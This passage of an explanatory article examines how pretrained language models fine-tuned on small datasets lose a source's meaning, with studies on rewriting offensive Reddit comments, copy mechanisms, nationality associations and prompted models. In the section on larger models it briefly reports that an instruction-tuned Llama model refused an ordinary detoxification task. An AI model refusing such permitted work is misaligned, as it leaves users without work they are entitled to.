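# Loss of the original meaning when pretrained language models are fine-tuned on small labelled datasets

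## What fine-tuning is and what counts as losing the meaning

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune it for a particular job by training it further on labelled pairs. Each pair has a source (the text to rewrite, summarize, translate or answer) and a reference (the version a person wrote for it). After a few hundred pairs, the model usually writes fluent text in the desired style. However, fluent output may not keep the source's meaning, so fluency can't be used to judge whether the meaning was kept.

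Suppose the task is to rewrite public notices in plainer English, and the source reads, "The clinic may refuse walk-in patients after 4 p.m. unless a nurse has already seen them." A good output would be "After 4 p.m. the clinic can turn away people without an appointment, but not if a nurse has already seen them." Here are some bad outputs that read just as smoothly.

- Omission, where content of the source goes missing: "After 4 p.m. the clinic can turn away people without an appointment." A patient whom a nurse saw at half past three might now go home.
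- Addition, where the output contains something that the source does not support: "After 4 p.m. the clinic can turn away people without an appointment, because it has fewer staff then, but not if a nurse has already seen them." The notice gave no reason at all.
- Distortion, where source content turns up in altered form: "After 4 p.m. the clinic has to turn away people without an appointment, unless a nurse has already seen them." A permission has become a duty.

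Researchers usually use the term "hallucinations" for additions and distortions in fluent text. The term does not cover omissions, though an omission can mislead a reader just as badly.

### Tokens, pretraining and two architectures

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Google's T5 has a list of 32,000 tokens, and Microsoft's DialoGPT has one of 50,257. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in the list. The software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. The output generated so far is called the prefix.

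Pretraining needs no human labels because the right answers are already in the text. Developers hide part of the text, or cut it off at some word, and train the model to produce what is missing. The choice of what to hide and the architecture vary between models.

T5 and Facebook's BART are encoder-decoders. The encoder turns the source into a list of vectors, one for each token, and each vector can draw on every other token in the source, earlier or later. The decoder then generates the output from the prefix and the encoder's vectors. DialoGPT is decoder-only, like OpenAI's GPT-2, on which it builds. The source and output form one long sequence, and each position draws only on the positions before it. In the clinic notice, such a model computes its vector for "refuse" without using "unless", which comes later, although the output tokens can draw on both words.

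In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) measured how much this restriction hurts performance. They fine-tuned several architectures on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying paragraph. A decoder-only model gave exactly the right answer 61.1% of the time. A model with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation, but which could use context from both directions within the source, reached 78.9%. The encoder-decoder, with twice the weights, reached 80.9%. The same models scored much closer together on news summarization, so the effect of the restriction depends a good deal on the task.

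BART is pretrained to restore damaged documents. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced spans of text, averaging three tokens, with one blank per span, and shuffled the order of the sentences. Because a blank can stand for several tokens or for none, the model also has to predict how much is missing. For the large released model, they masked 30% of the tokens in each document. The correct output was always the complete original, so most of it was already in the input, with the sentences out of order. The training text was 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages.

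Raffel and colleagues pretrained T5 to fill gaps in text. They removed 15% of the tokens and trained the model to output only the missing pieces, each with a marker for its gap. In their example, "for inviting" and "last" are removed from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week," and the correct output contains only those three words and their markers. The text came from about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up web pages. For the released T5 models, they also mixed supervised tasks, including summarization and translation, into the pretraining. These models have therefore already been trained to turn sources into references before anyone fine-tunes them.

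Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained DialoGPT to continue conversations. They collected 147 million exchanges, about 1.8 billion words, from Reddit comment chains dated 2005 to 2017, and joined the turns of each exchange into one text. The model learned to predict each reply, token by token, from the preceding turns. Replies seldom restate the comments they answer, so of these pretraining tasks, this one has the least to do with keeping the content of the input.

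### The training loss, and what "small" means

Fine-tuning picks up where pretraining stopped. In full fine-tuning, training updates all of the model's weights; cheaper variants freeze most of them. Either way the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is normally the same. For a source x and a reference made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

or, in words: go through the reference token by token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and add up the negative logarithms. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, write this sum over all pairs in the training set and describe it as the de facto standard for translation systems.

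The sum has no term for meaning. Suppose the reference for the clinic notice contains the word "can", and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, with "must" as the main rival. That adds 0.69 to the sum. The same uncertainty between "people" and "patients" also adds 0.69, though only the choice between "can" and "must" matters to someone reading the notice.

Training also differs from use. The tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁ in the formula come from the reference, so during training the model always continues a correct prefix, which is called teacher forcing. In use there is no reference, and the model has to continue its own output. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that early mistakes can then grow quickly, because a wrong token leads the model into situations that never occurred in training. Their remedy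 was to choose at random, for each token during training, whether to continue from the reference's token or the model's own, using the model's own more often as training went on. For image captions, this raised a score of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Correct prefixes are still useful in training, since using only the model's own tokens lowered the score to 11.2.

The mismatch can make a translation lose the source's meaning while remaining fluent. Wang and Sennrich trained a German-English system on medical text and had bilingual raters judge its translations. On medical text, 1 to 2% were fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 33 to 35% on other material, such as law, the Koran and subtitles. For example, the system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it." When they continued the training with a method that avoids the mismatch by scoring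 whole translations sampled from the model, the share on other material fell to between 26 and 29%. This reduction of about a fifth shows that the mismatch causes some of the lost meaning, but most of the loss has other causes. Wang and Sennrich note a dispute over how much the mismatch matters, with earlier work arguing that researchers had overstated it. Work on the problem has continued with large language models. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) warns that the coin-tossing remedy has its own flaw, because a mixture of reference tokens and the model's tokens can drift far from the reference in meaning as well as in wording.

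A small dataset here means about 50 pairs to a few thousand. *MinTL* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned T5 and BART on 400, 800 and 1,600 dialogues in which a customer looks for hotels, trains and the like. Each dialogue has several turns, so the number of training examples is higher. After 400 dialogues, the BART system offered a suitable hotel or train 75% of the time, compared with 85% after training on the full set of 8,438. DAMD, a purpose-built system, reached 57% on the same 400, which shows why people fine-tune pretrained models when they have little data. But the BART system both made a suitable offer and answered everything the customer asked for in 61% of dialogues, down from 75% with full data.

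For comparison, a standard collection of BBC articles for training summarizers has about 204,000 pairs. T5-Base, the second smallest of the five released sizes of T5, has roughly 220 million weights, or more than 100,000 weights per pair in a set of 2,000. A set that small can teach a model a style, but much of the model's other behavior still depends on what it learned in pretraining.

### What the output has to keep

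An output preserves the meaning of its source if accepting either one commits the reader to the same content, except for what the task asks to change. This exception makes the definition harder to apply, but it is necessary because a summary has to leave things out and a polite version of a rude comment has to lose the rudeness.

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) had raters compare complex sentences with simpler versions and mark deletions, insertions and substitutions, which correspond to omissions, additions and distortions. The raters graded each of the three 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a real change that kept the main idea, and 2 for the loss of the main idea, with a separate label for gibberish. A sentence about the singer Curtis Mayfield's message-oriented records got a 1 for losing the titles of two songs. A sentence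 from a licence for written documents, which allowed people to add short cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document, got a 2 for losing those four words. Without them, the sentence seems to allow cover texts in the unmodified version as well, which the original implicitly forbids.

Entailment distinguishes these cases better than the number of missing words does. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees or strongly implies the truth of the second. The original Mayfield sentence entails its shortened version, which just contains less information. The original licence does not entail its shortened version, because removing a condition widened the permission, and the clinic notice without its nurse fails in the same way. A summary can therefore leave out a great deal safely, provided that the source entails everything the summary still states. A rewrite that is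 supposed to keep all the content should also entail the source. Entailment alone is still not enough, because "Mayfield made records" follows from the original but misses its point.

Simplifying text into short, direct sentences can easily remove hedges, but it can also add them. One medical source in Devaraj and colleagues reported no difference in operating time or complication rates. The output said there was not enough evidence to determine whether there was an important difference. An instruction to use simpler words doesn't justify this change, because finding no difference and being unable to tell are separate results. A patient may not notice, but a doctor choosing between two operations would want to know which result the researchers had.

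Negation seems to be the clearest case of lost meaning. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a Chinese sentence saying that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." The translation gets the name wrong and reverses the claim. However, a set of rewritten insults shows that counting negative words would be a poor test for lost meaning.

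For that set, three sociolinguists rewrote about 2,000 offensive Reddit comments to remove the offence while keeping the writer's intent (Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, 2022, *APPDIA*). They were told to discard any comment where this was impossible. One rewrite changes "you're an idiot" to "you're not competent". The added "not" doesn't reverse the meaning, because the rewrite makes the same judgement less harshly, as the task required.

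Other rewrites in the set are harder to classify. One commenter demands to know what "backward" country somebody lives in, and the rewrite is "What country do you live in?" The original was more a taunt than a real question, but the rewrite reads as curiosity. If the writer had only contempt to express, removing it left nothing to preserve, and the comment arguably belonged with the discards. Another commenter says to hell with peaceful protest, and the rewrite says that peaceful protest won't work. The task justifies removing the profanity, but it doesn't seem to justify adding a prediction that the commenter never made.

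People disagree about whether a sentence's meaning has changed, and more about some kinds of change than others. When Devaraj and colleagues had three raters judge each reference sentence, agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.64 for omissions, 0.43 for additions and only 0.20 for distortions. Agreement on distortions may be low partly because they were rare in those human-written sentences, which left few cases to agree on. Still, the low agreement is a reason not to treat any count of distortions as exact.

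### Faithful and true

So far we have compared the output only with the source, not with the facts. If a source states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a faithful output repeats the error, and an output that corrects it is true but unfaithful. A reader may prefer the correction, but not when the task is to translate a witness statement.

Models also produce true statements that the source does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. A fine-tuned GPT-2's summary of it mentioned the "2016" election. The article never gives the year, but it happens to be correct and also appears in the journalist's own summary. The same sentence referred to a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist; the article was about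 Zac Goldsmith. A reader could not tell from the sentence alone which detail was correct.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check summaries of 500 articles. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that isn't in it. These correspond roughly to distortions and additions. The most faithful system, which started from a pretrained model, hallucinated in 73% of its summaries. Only 8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Treating an unsupported addition as an error was therefore nearly always correct for models of that generation. The pretrained system had a higher share of true additions than the others, so the share may well be higher still in models with more factual knowledge. Additions would then be less harmful on average and harder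 to catch.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues would accept one if it improves the summary, and say that the field has reached no consensus. Ji and colleagues find little tolerance for hallucination in summarization and in text generated from data, but more in open-ended chat, where replies that only repeat what is already known are dull. For text simplification, *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) separates statements that contradict the source from false statements that contradict general knowledge but not the source. The year 2016 would fit neither category, but the scheme of Devaraj and colleagues would record it as an insertion, probably a mild one. Two studies can therefore report different error rates even if their models behave the same way. The stricter rule, which judges the output only against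 the source, is practical because a checker can apply it without knowing whether a claim is true.

Much of the research on fine-tuned models reports automatic scores in place of such judgements. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed the oldest of the common ones, which measures how far the word sequences in an output match those in a reference. *N-Gram Matching Metrics* gives four words as the typical maximum length for these sequences. *BERTScore* (2019) replaces exact matches with the similarity between vectors that a language model computes for each token in its context. Both scores normally compare the output with the reference, so an experimenter who wants to measure how much of the source survives has to put the source in the reference's place, as Atwell and colleagues did in one comparison. A model that copies its input unchanged then gets a perfect score.

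## What the models do by default: BART and T5 copy, DialoGPT replies

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights mostly in response to references the model predicts badly. Training on a small dataset therefore replaces only part of the model's earlier behavior. BART, T5 and DialoGPT learned different things in pretraining, so they can fail in different ways on the same pairs.

A model that tends to copy can already predict most of the tokens in a rewriting task. Suppose a reference has twenty tokens, and seventeen of them come straight from the source. If the model gives each of the seventeen a probability of 0.95, together they add only 0.9 to the loss. If it gives the three changed tokens 0.05 each, they add 9.0, so training mainly adjusts the model's predictions for the changed tokens. But the right change differs from pair to pair, while copying is right for most tokens in every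 pair. After a few hundred pairs, the model may still copy words that it should have replaced.

By default, DialoGPT replies to its input instead of copying it, because it was pretrained on Reddit threads, where the text after a comment is someone's answer to it. The fine-tuning data instead pairs each comment with a politer version of itself. If fine-tuning only partly overcomes the tendency to reply, the output may have the right subject and tone but different content from the original comment.

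### The Reddit experiment

Atwell and colleagues compared the three models on their set of offensive comments and rewrites. They collected comments from 14 Reddit forums, used a classifier to keep the ones that looked offensive, and checked which of these the moderators later removed. The sociolinguists produced 1,981 pairs from about 5,800 removed comments. Each pair includes the comment or post that the original comment replied to. About 1,585 pairs (80%) went into training, 10% into development and 10% into the final test.

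They fine-tuned BART-base, T5-base and DialoGPT-medium with the same settings, for ten passes over the training pairs. They then measured how much each output overlapped with the original comment and with the sociolinguist's rewrite, and ran the offensiveness classifier on the outputs.

| | BLEU against the original | BERTScore against the original | BLEU against the human rewrite | Judged inoffensive |
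|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 76.2 | 78.4 | 65.1 | 44.7% |
| T5-base | 74.8 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 51.3% |
| DialoGPT-medium | 45.3 | 49.4 | 42.5 | 66.3% |
| Human rewrites | 60.06 | – | – | 68% |

BART and T5 stayed closer to the original wording than the sociolinguists did, but left about half of the comments offensive. DialoGPT removed the offence almost as often as the sociolinguists but kept much less of the wording. The sociolinguists' figures cover the whole dataset and the models' figures cover only the test comments, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

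BART and T5 copied only partly, making an effective change in roughly half of the cases. A model that changed nothing would have scored 100 in the first column and 0% in the last, because the classifier had flagged every original comment.

If the human rewrites score about 60 BLEU with the originals as the reference, the untouched originals should score somewhere near 60 with the rewrites as the reference, although BLEU isn't exactly symmetrical. BART's score of 65.1 against the human rewrites is therefore only a little better than leaving the text unchanged would score, and DialoGPT's 42.5 is worse.

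The classifier also makes mistakes, such as flagging the sentence "a rape victim should not be the one to blame" as offensive. Atwell and colleagues think the sociolinguists actually removed the offence from more than 68% of the comments.

A low overlap score can come from a good paraphrase as well as from lost meaning, so the outputs themselves are better evidence. One commenter accused Republicans of inventing narratives that feed a persecution complex and justify hatred of everyone outside their religious camp. The sociolinguist's version dropped the persecution complex and the crude ending, but kept the Republicans and the hatred. DialoGPT's output begins "Just like Democrats creating themselves a narrative" and goes on to accuse the Democrats of hating people who aren't on their side. It reads well apart from one grammatical slip, and by the task's standards it is no longer offensive,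 but it attributes to the commenter an attack on the other party. Swapping the parties changes only one word out of eighteen, so it barely affects a score based on word overlap.

One output isn't enough to show why this happened. The two party names appear in the same kinds of sentences, so a language model is likely to treat either one as plausible. The fine-tuning data may also have contributed. Its largest source, a conservative forum, supplied 457 of the 1,981 pairs, and attacks on Democrats are presumably more common there.

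A shorter example fits DialoGPT's pretraining more clearly. A commenter wrote "Youre soft as baby s***", which the sociolinguist changed to "Youre really soft". DialoGPT produced "Youre being so rude". This makes no sense as a rewrite, because the commenter wasn't complaining about rudeness, but the person being insulted might have replied that way.

### Discourse-relation tokens

In a small pilot, Atwell and colleagues noticed that DialoGPT's outputs often lost the connection between a comment and the one it answered. For example, a commenter wrote "This is evil" about emotionally manipulative behavior described in the previous comment, and DialoGPT's version lost the link to that behavior. They therefore tried adding extra tokens to the source with information about such links.

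The tokens come from two systems for describing how parts of a text relate. The Penn Discourse Treebank labels relations between neighboring stretches of text, such as cause or contrast. A relation is explicit if a word like "because" signals it and implicit if the reader has to infer it. Rhetorical Structure Theory arranges a whole text as a tree of relations. Atwell and colleagues applied the first system within each comment, adding tokens to mark each relation and where the related stretches begin and end. They applied the second to the comment and its parent together, then added a token before the comment for the relation at the top of the tree. Automatic parsers supplied all the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned DialoGPT on the marked-up comments.

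With both kinds of token, BLEU against the original rose from 45.3 to 49.6 and BERTScore from 49.4 to 52.6, averaged over three runs. The share of inoffensive outputs rose only slightly, from 66.3% to 67.7%. The single token for the link to the parent comment raised BLEU by 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 for all the tokens inside the comment. The combined BLEU gain of 4.3 points closes a little under a third of the gap to the human rewrites.

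For the example about the two parties, the new model produced "Republicans create their own narratives to justify themselves." This names the correct party again but leaves out the hatred, so the model now omits part of the meaning instead of distorting it. For the insult about softness, it produced "Youre quite soft", which is a good rewrite.

It's uncertain whether the discourse relations caused the improvement, because the parsers were often wrong. The parser for implicit relations had an accuracy of about 58% on the news text it was built for. The parser for the links between comments recognized some relations fairly well, but scored only 0.08 out of 1 on causes and 0 on evaluations, which must be common in arguments on Reddit. Atwell and colleagues also tried discarding the labels the parsers were least confident in. With the stricter of two cut-offs, BLEU fell from 49.6 to 47.8, and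 they concluded that even uncertain labels carry useful information. But BLEU would also fall if extra tokens helped regardless of whether their labels were correct. An experiment with randomly chosen labels could distinguish these explanations, but they did not report one.

The human evaluation and the scores both favour the new version of DialoGPT, but the evaluation is too small to be convincing. One of the expert annotators compared the two versions' outputs for 100 comments, in shuffled order, and judged that the new version preserved the content better in 48 cases and the old one in 36, with 16 ties. By a sign test, which leaves out the ties, a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. The figure is also about 23% for the annotator's overall preference, which was 40 to 29.

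Among comments that contain a discourse relation, the annotator preferred the new version's content 56% of the time and the old version's 30%. Atwell and colleagues don't give the number of these comments, but every percentage for this group is even, which would fit a group of 50. The split would then be 28 to 15, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. The remedy may well work, particularly for comments with a discourse relation, but one person's judgements of so few pairs can't show this reliably.

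### Which difference between the models matters

Atwell and colleagues attribute DialoGPT's success at removing offence to its pretraining on Reddit, whereas BART and T5 learned from web pages and more formal text. However, the models differ in other ways. DialoGPT-medium has about 345 million weights, compared with 220 million for T5-base and 140 million for BART-base, and is the only decoder-only model of the three. The shared training settings may also have suited one model better than another.

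Pretraining also does not fully explain the copying. BART learned to reproduce whole documents from inputs that already contained most of the text, so it could be expected to stay close to the source. But T5 copied almost as much, even though it learned mainly to output only the missing pieces. The supervised tasks in T5's pretraining may have encouraged copying, or encoder-decoders may learn easily from pairs that share most of their words.

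GPT-2 would have been the most useful addition, since it has DialoGPT's architecture without the training on Reddit replies. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022) included it in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, but for a different task. They fine-tuned BART, T5, DialoGPT, GPT-2 and BERT (an encoder that they adapted for generation) to answer hateful comments with reasoned objections, training on 4,003 of their 5,003 pairs. Two trained annotators then rated each model's replies to 200 hateful comments from 1 to 5. For each comment, the annotators saw only the model's candidate that overlapped most with the human-written reply, so the ratings show the models at close to their best.

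BART's replies were the most suitable, at 3.79, but the annotators gave them only 2.55 for how specifically they addressed the comment. BART also reused phrases across its replies far more than DialoGPT, with a repetition rate of 20.7 compared with 8.2. T5's replies were the least suitable, at 2.87. GPT-2 scored slightly higher than DialoGPT on both suitability (3.56 to 3.39) and specificity (2.88 to 2.76), so pretraining on Reddit conversations brought no visible benefit, even though the task was to write replies.

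These results don't show how GPT-2 would have rewritten the Reddit comments, but they suggest that copying is not a fixed trait of BART and T5. When the references share few words with the source, copying helps little, and BART produces safe, generic sentences instead. BART and T5 behaved alike on rewriting but quite differently on replying, so their similar scores on the Reddit comments are probably due in large part to the task.

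### Copy mechanisms, and changing more with 400 pairs

Copying is useful when a rewrite should change very little, and BART doesn't always copy enough. In *Sound Natural*, Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues (2020) worked on voice assistants that pass on messages. If a user tells the assistant to ask Brad whether he has the user's keys, the message to Brad should be "do you have my keys". They collected about 3,000 requests, 57% of which needed no change to the message, and fine-tuned the large version of BART on 70% of the requests. The model sometimes replaced people's names and other proper nouns.

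A mistake of this kind is possible because BART builds even a copied word by choosing from its full list of about 50,000 tokens. Any similar name is therefore a candidate. Einolghozati and colleagues added a copy mechanism, which gives the model a second way to produce a token. At each step the model computes one probability distribution over the full list and another over just the tokens in the source. It then mixes the two:

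P = (1 − α) P_vocabulary + α P_copy

The model recomputes the weight α at each step, so it can copy a name and then generate a verb. Adding the copying part to a pretrained model only for fine-tuning does little by itself, because the existing generator already works well and the copying part starts from random values. The researchers instead started the copying part from the average of the attention weights in BART's last layer. They also added a penalty to the loss whenever the model gave a copying probability below 0.9 to a reference token that appears in the source.

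Adding the copy mechanism to BART raised the share of outputs that exactly matched the main human version only slightly, from 88.2% to 89.3%, but it changed the kinds of error more. Of plain BART's mismatches, 59% were acceptable alternatives, 24% were copying errors (mostly wrong names), and 4% had invented or missing content. With the copy mechanism, copying errors fell to 8% of mismatches, but invented or missing content rose to 14%.

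On a test set of about 600 requests, these percentages mean that plain BART made roughly 17 copying errors and 3 other errors of meaning, while BART with the copy mechanism made roughly 5 and 9. The total fell from 20 to 14. The mechanism probably helps, but the increase in other errors offsets some of the benefit, and all these counts are small.

LaserTagger, which edits the source instead of writing a new text, can keep nearly every word and still garble the meaning. It marks each word to keep or delete and can insert phrases from a short list. When the message needed no change, it scored 97.2%, the highest of the trained models. But by the same calculation, it made about 3 copying errors and 19 other errors of meaning, more than either version of BART. One of its outputs, "did you I leave my sunglasses there", makes it unclear who left the sunglasses.

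When a task calls for larger changes, it is hard to make BART change the text enough. Mukherjee and Dušek (2023), in *Leveraging Low-resource Parallel Data for Text Style Transfer*, fine-tuned BART-base on 400 pairs to turn positive restaurant and shop reviews negative, and negative ones positive, while keeping the subject of each review. Plain fine-tuning produced the right sentiment only 55.4% of the time. BLEU against the source was 33.8, too low for all the failures to have been simple copies.

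Mukherjee and Dušek then improved the model. A lower learning rate and smaller batches raised the share of outputs with the right sentiment to 61.7%. Further adjustments and a label for the sentiment in the input raised it to 67.7%. They also had the model write 2,000 new training pairs, kept the best 1,000, and added a reward to the loss for outputs that a classifier labelled with the right sentiment. This brought the share to 78.4%, while BLEU against the source stayed at 33.9, so a model can remove more of the old style without losing content. The effect of the learning rate is also a reason to be cautious about the Reddit experiment, which used the same settings for three different models.

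### Associations carried over from pretraining

Researchers can change names systematically to test whether swaps like Republicans for Democrats come from pretraining. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, did this for nationalities. They took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies that state the person's nationality and changed only the name, to that of someone from another country. They then used fine-tuned models to summarize the altered text and counted how often the summary gave the nationality that went with the new name.

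In one example, the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara in the source text, which still described a former athlete from France and a French champion. BART's summary described him as "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", none of which was in the source.

BART made this kind of error in 27.1% of summaries when the new name was Asian, 13.1% when it was European, 3.7% when it was African and 2.8% when it came from the Americas. PEGASUS, which Google pretrained for summarization, made far fewer errors (4.6% for Asian names) but was also worst on Asian names. It copied about 8.5 tokens in a row from the source on average, compared with 2 for BART, and this copying preserved the stated nationality, much as it preserves names in messages.

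Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia and found error rates of 4% for Germany and 2% for France, compared with 26% for China and 32% for Vietnam. This suggests that the models were not simply remembering the Wikipedia biographies of the people whose names they saw, which should in any case have affected famous people from every country.

To connect the errors with pretraining, they had the models complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country before fine-tuning. BART gave the expected country for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European ones, 35% of African ones and 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, the strength of the association between name and country had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rate of errors in summaries, for both BART and PEGASUS. The correlation was above 0.9 when they fine-tuned BART on articles from CNN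 and the Daily Mail, or from the New York Times, instead of the BBC.

This is good evidence that the associations survive fine-tuning. The ranking of the countries persisted across three sets of news articles, so it is unlikely that any one of them created it. The BBC collection is also over a hundred times as large as the Reddit set. Ladhak and colleagues don't explain where the associations come from. They mention stereotypes in the pretraining text, but also the simpler possibility that Korean or Vietnamese names are more clearly tied to one country than Swahili names, since several countries use Swahili.

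Changing fewer weights reduced the errors. Ladhak and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only adapters, which are small layers added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Adapters cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, with only a slight drop in the summaries' overlap with the references. Training only the last layer of the decoder cut it to 4.6%, but the summaries copied more and overlapped less with the references. Asian names still had the highest error rates in every case. The result suggests that full fine-tuning makes a model more likely to use its pretrained associations, even though frozen weights might be expected to preserve more of them.

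Training on deliberately perturbed examples can also reduce these errors. In *AdvSumm* (2025), this method gave much lower error rates for Asian nationalities than the ordinary BART summarizer, although the rates rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

There is also evidence that pretraining matters less in other tasks. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced the biases of pretrained models before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks. This did little to reduce discrimination in the finished classifiers, and the biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences better. The findings are compatible because a classifier can only choose among a few labels, which it learns to use from the fine-tuning data, while a summarizer can produce any fact that it associates with a name.

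*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) looked for the same influence in single words. It compared a summarizer's predictions with those of the pretrained model and of a summarizer fine-tuned without articles, both run without the source. In some cases the real summarizer's prediction matched the pretrained model's but not that of the summarizer fine-tuned without articles, so the word probably came from pretraining. This was more common for a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles than for the BBC collection. The paper attributes the difference to the pretrained model likely having memorized some of the CNN and Daily Mail articles and their summaries. In the BBC collection, it found stock phrases that the model had picked up in fine-tuning.

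### Larger models, prompted and fine-tuned

Developers can now describe the rewriting task to a large model in a prompt, with or without examples, instead of fine-tuning a small one. In 2023, prompting seemed to preserve less of the original content than fine-tuning did. Mukherjee and Dušek gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) ten examples of rewritten reviews. It got the sentiment right 95.4% of the time, well ahead of their fine-tuned BART. But when people rated 100 outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the content, ChatGPT averaged 2.75 and BART 3.96.

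A year later, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a similar task in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, and the loss of content had disappeared. People rated its English outputs 4.98 for content. Different instructions to the raters might explain some of the difference. But GPT-3.5's BLEU against the source had also risen from 19.4 to 44.7, so the outputs must have changed too, perhaps because of the prompt or an update to the model. A prompted model evidently doesn't always rewrite to the same extent.

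The 2024 study also tested open models with 6 to 8 billion weights on removing toxicity from English text, and they failed in the same two ways as the small models on Reddit. Without examples, BLOOM-7B produced clean text only 8.6% of the time, with a BLEU of 39.0 against the source. Zephyr-7B produced clean text 96.8% of the time, but its BLEU was 13.2. Both are decoder-only models, so this split can occur without a difference in architecture. The instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B refused the task.

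In these tests, fine-tuning on 400 pairs improved both the style of the open models' outputs and their closeness to the source, even though it changed only a small part of the weights. It also greatly narrowed the gap between the models. BLOOMz-7B, a relative of BLOOM, went from 14.2% clean outputs to 92.4%, and its BLEU against the source rose from 34.4 to 40.7. Llama-3-8B reached 96.8% with a BLEU of 45.2, compared with 96.6% and 38.6 for GPT-3.5 with examples.

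Developers can even leave all of the model's weights unchanged. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) trained only a set of vectors that the model processes before the input. On a dataset with 9,551 training pairs, average toxicity fell from 0.775 to 0.213, and they report that the outputs largely kept the original meaning.

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, a competition to detoxify 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. Entrants had at least 400 training pairs for nine of the languages. Each sentence's automatic score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, for low toxicity, similarity of content, and fluency. These scores are then averaged over all sentences.

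| | Automatic score, nine languages | Language-model judge, nine languages | Automatic score, Tatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Best entry in each column | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.617 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.562 | 0.676 | 0.360 |
| Unchanged copy of the source | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.510 |

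mT0, a multilingual relative of T5, beat GPT-4 on the nine languages by both measures. On the six languages for which it had no training pairs, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, 0.579 to 0.572. The organizers gave GPT-4 and o3-mini one basic prompt without examples. The entry that came first with the language-model judge also used prompting, but with examples and step-by-step reasoning. It had a DeepSeek model write several versions of each sentence and then picked one by its similarity to the source and its low toxicity.

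The human rewrites score far higher than every system on the automatic metric. But this metric partly measures similarity to those same rewrites, which gives them an advantage. It also favors models that have learned the annotators' style from the training pairs. The judge, a Llama model that the organizers fine-tuned on human ratings from earlier competitions, rated the best entry almost as high as the human rewrites overall and higher in English, 0.893 to 0.846. In English it also gave prompted o3-mini 0.893, compared with 0.843 for mT0. So for English, the advantage of fine-tuning depends on how the outputs are judged.

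The human rewrites are not a perfect standard either. When the organizers used another language model to check the 600 French rewrites, it classified about 3% as having lost some or all of their content.

In Tatar, a Turkic language with relatively little text online, however, GPT-4 and o3-mini scored lower than an unchanged copy of the toxic source. Unchanged copies get a generous score under this metric, but the result still means that the two models lost more in content and fluency than they gained by removing insults. The best entry combined mT0 with a list of replacements for toxic words. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a newer system built specifically for Tatar, with additional training pairs. The paper concludes that automatic detoxification is still far from the human level, especially in languages with few resources, and attributes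 this to the practice of using one multilingual model for every language.

GPT-4 and o3-mini are now several generations old, and the competition has no newer results. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists five tasks for this year, and detoxification isn't one of them.

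## How fluent continuation outweighs the source text

When DialoGPT turned an attack on Republicans into an attack on Democrats, the sentence was still fluent. A language model computes each token's probability from the source and the prefix together. The prefix alone is usually enough to predict which tokens would be fluent, but the source is needed to determine which of them is right. If the source has too little influence, the model still writes fluent sentences but fills them with whatever usually appears in sentences of that kind.

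### The prior and the evidence

Probability theory gives an exact way to separate the two influences. Write x for the source and yₜ for the next token. The probability of the two occurring together, given the prefix, factors in two ways:

p(x, yₜ | prefix) = p(x | prefix) × p(yₜ | x, prefix)

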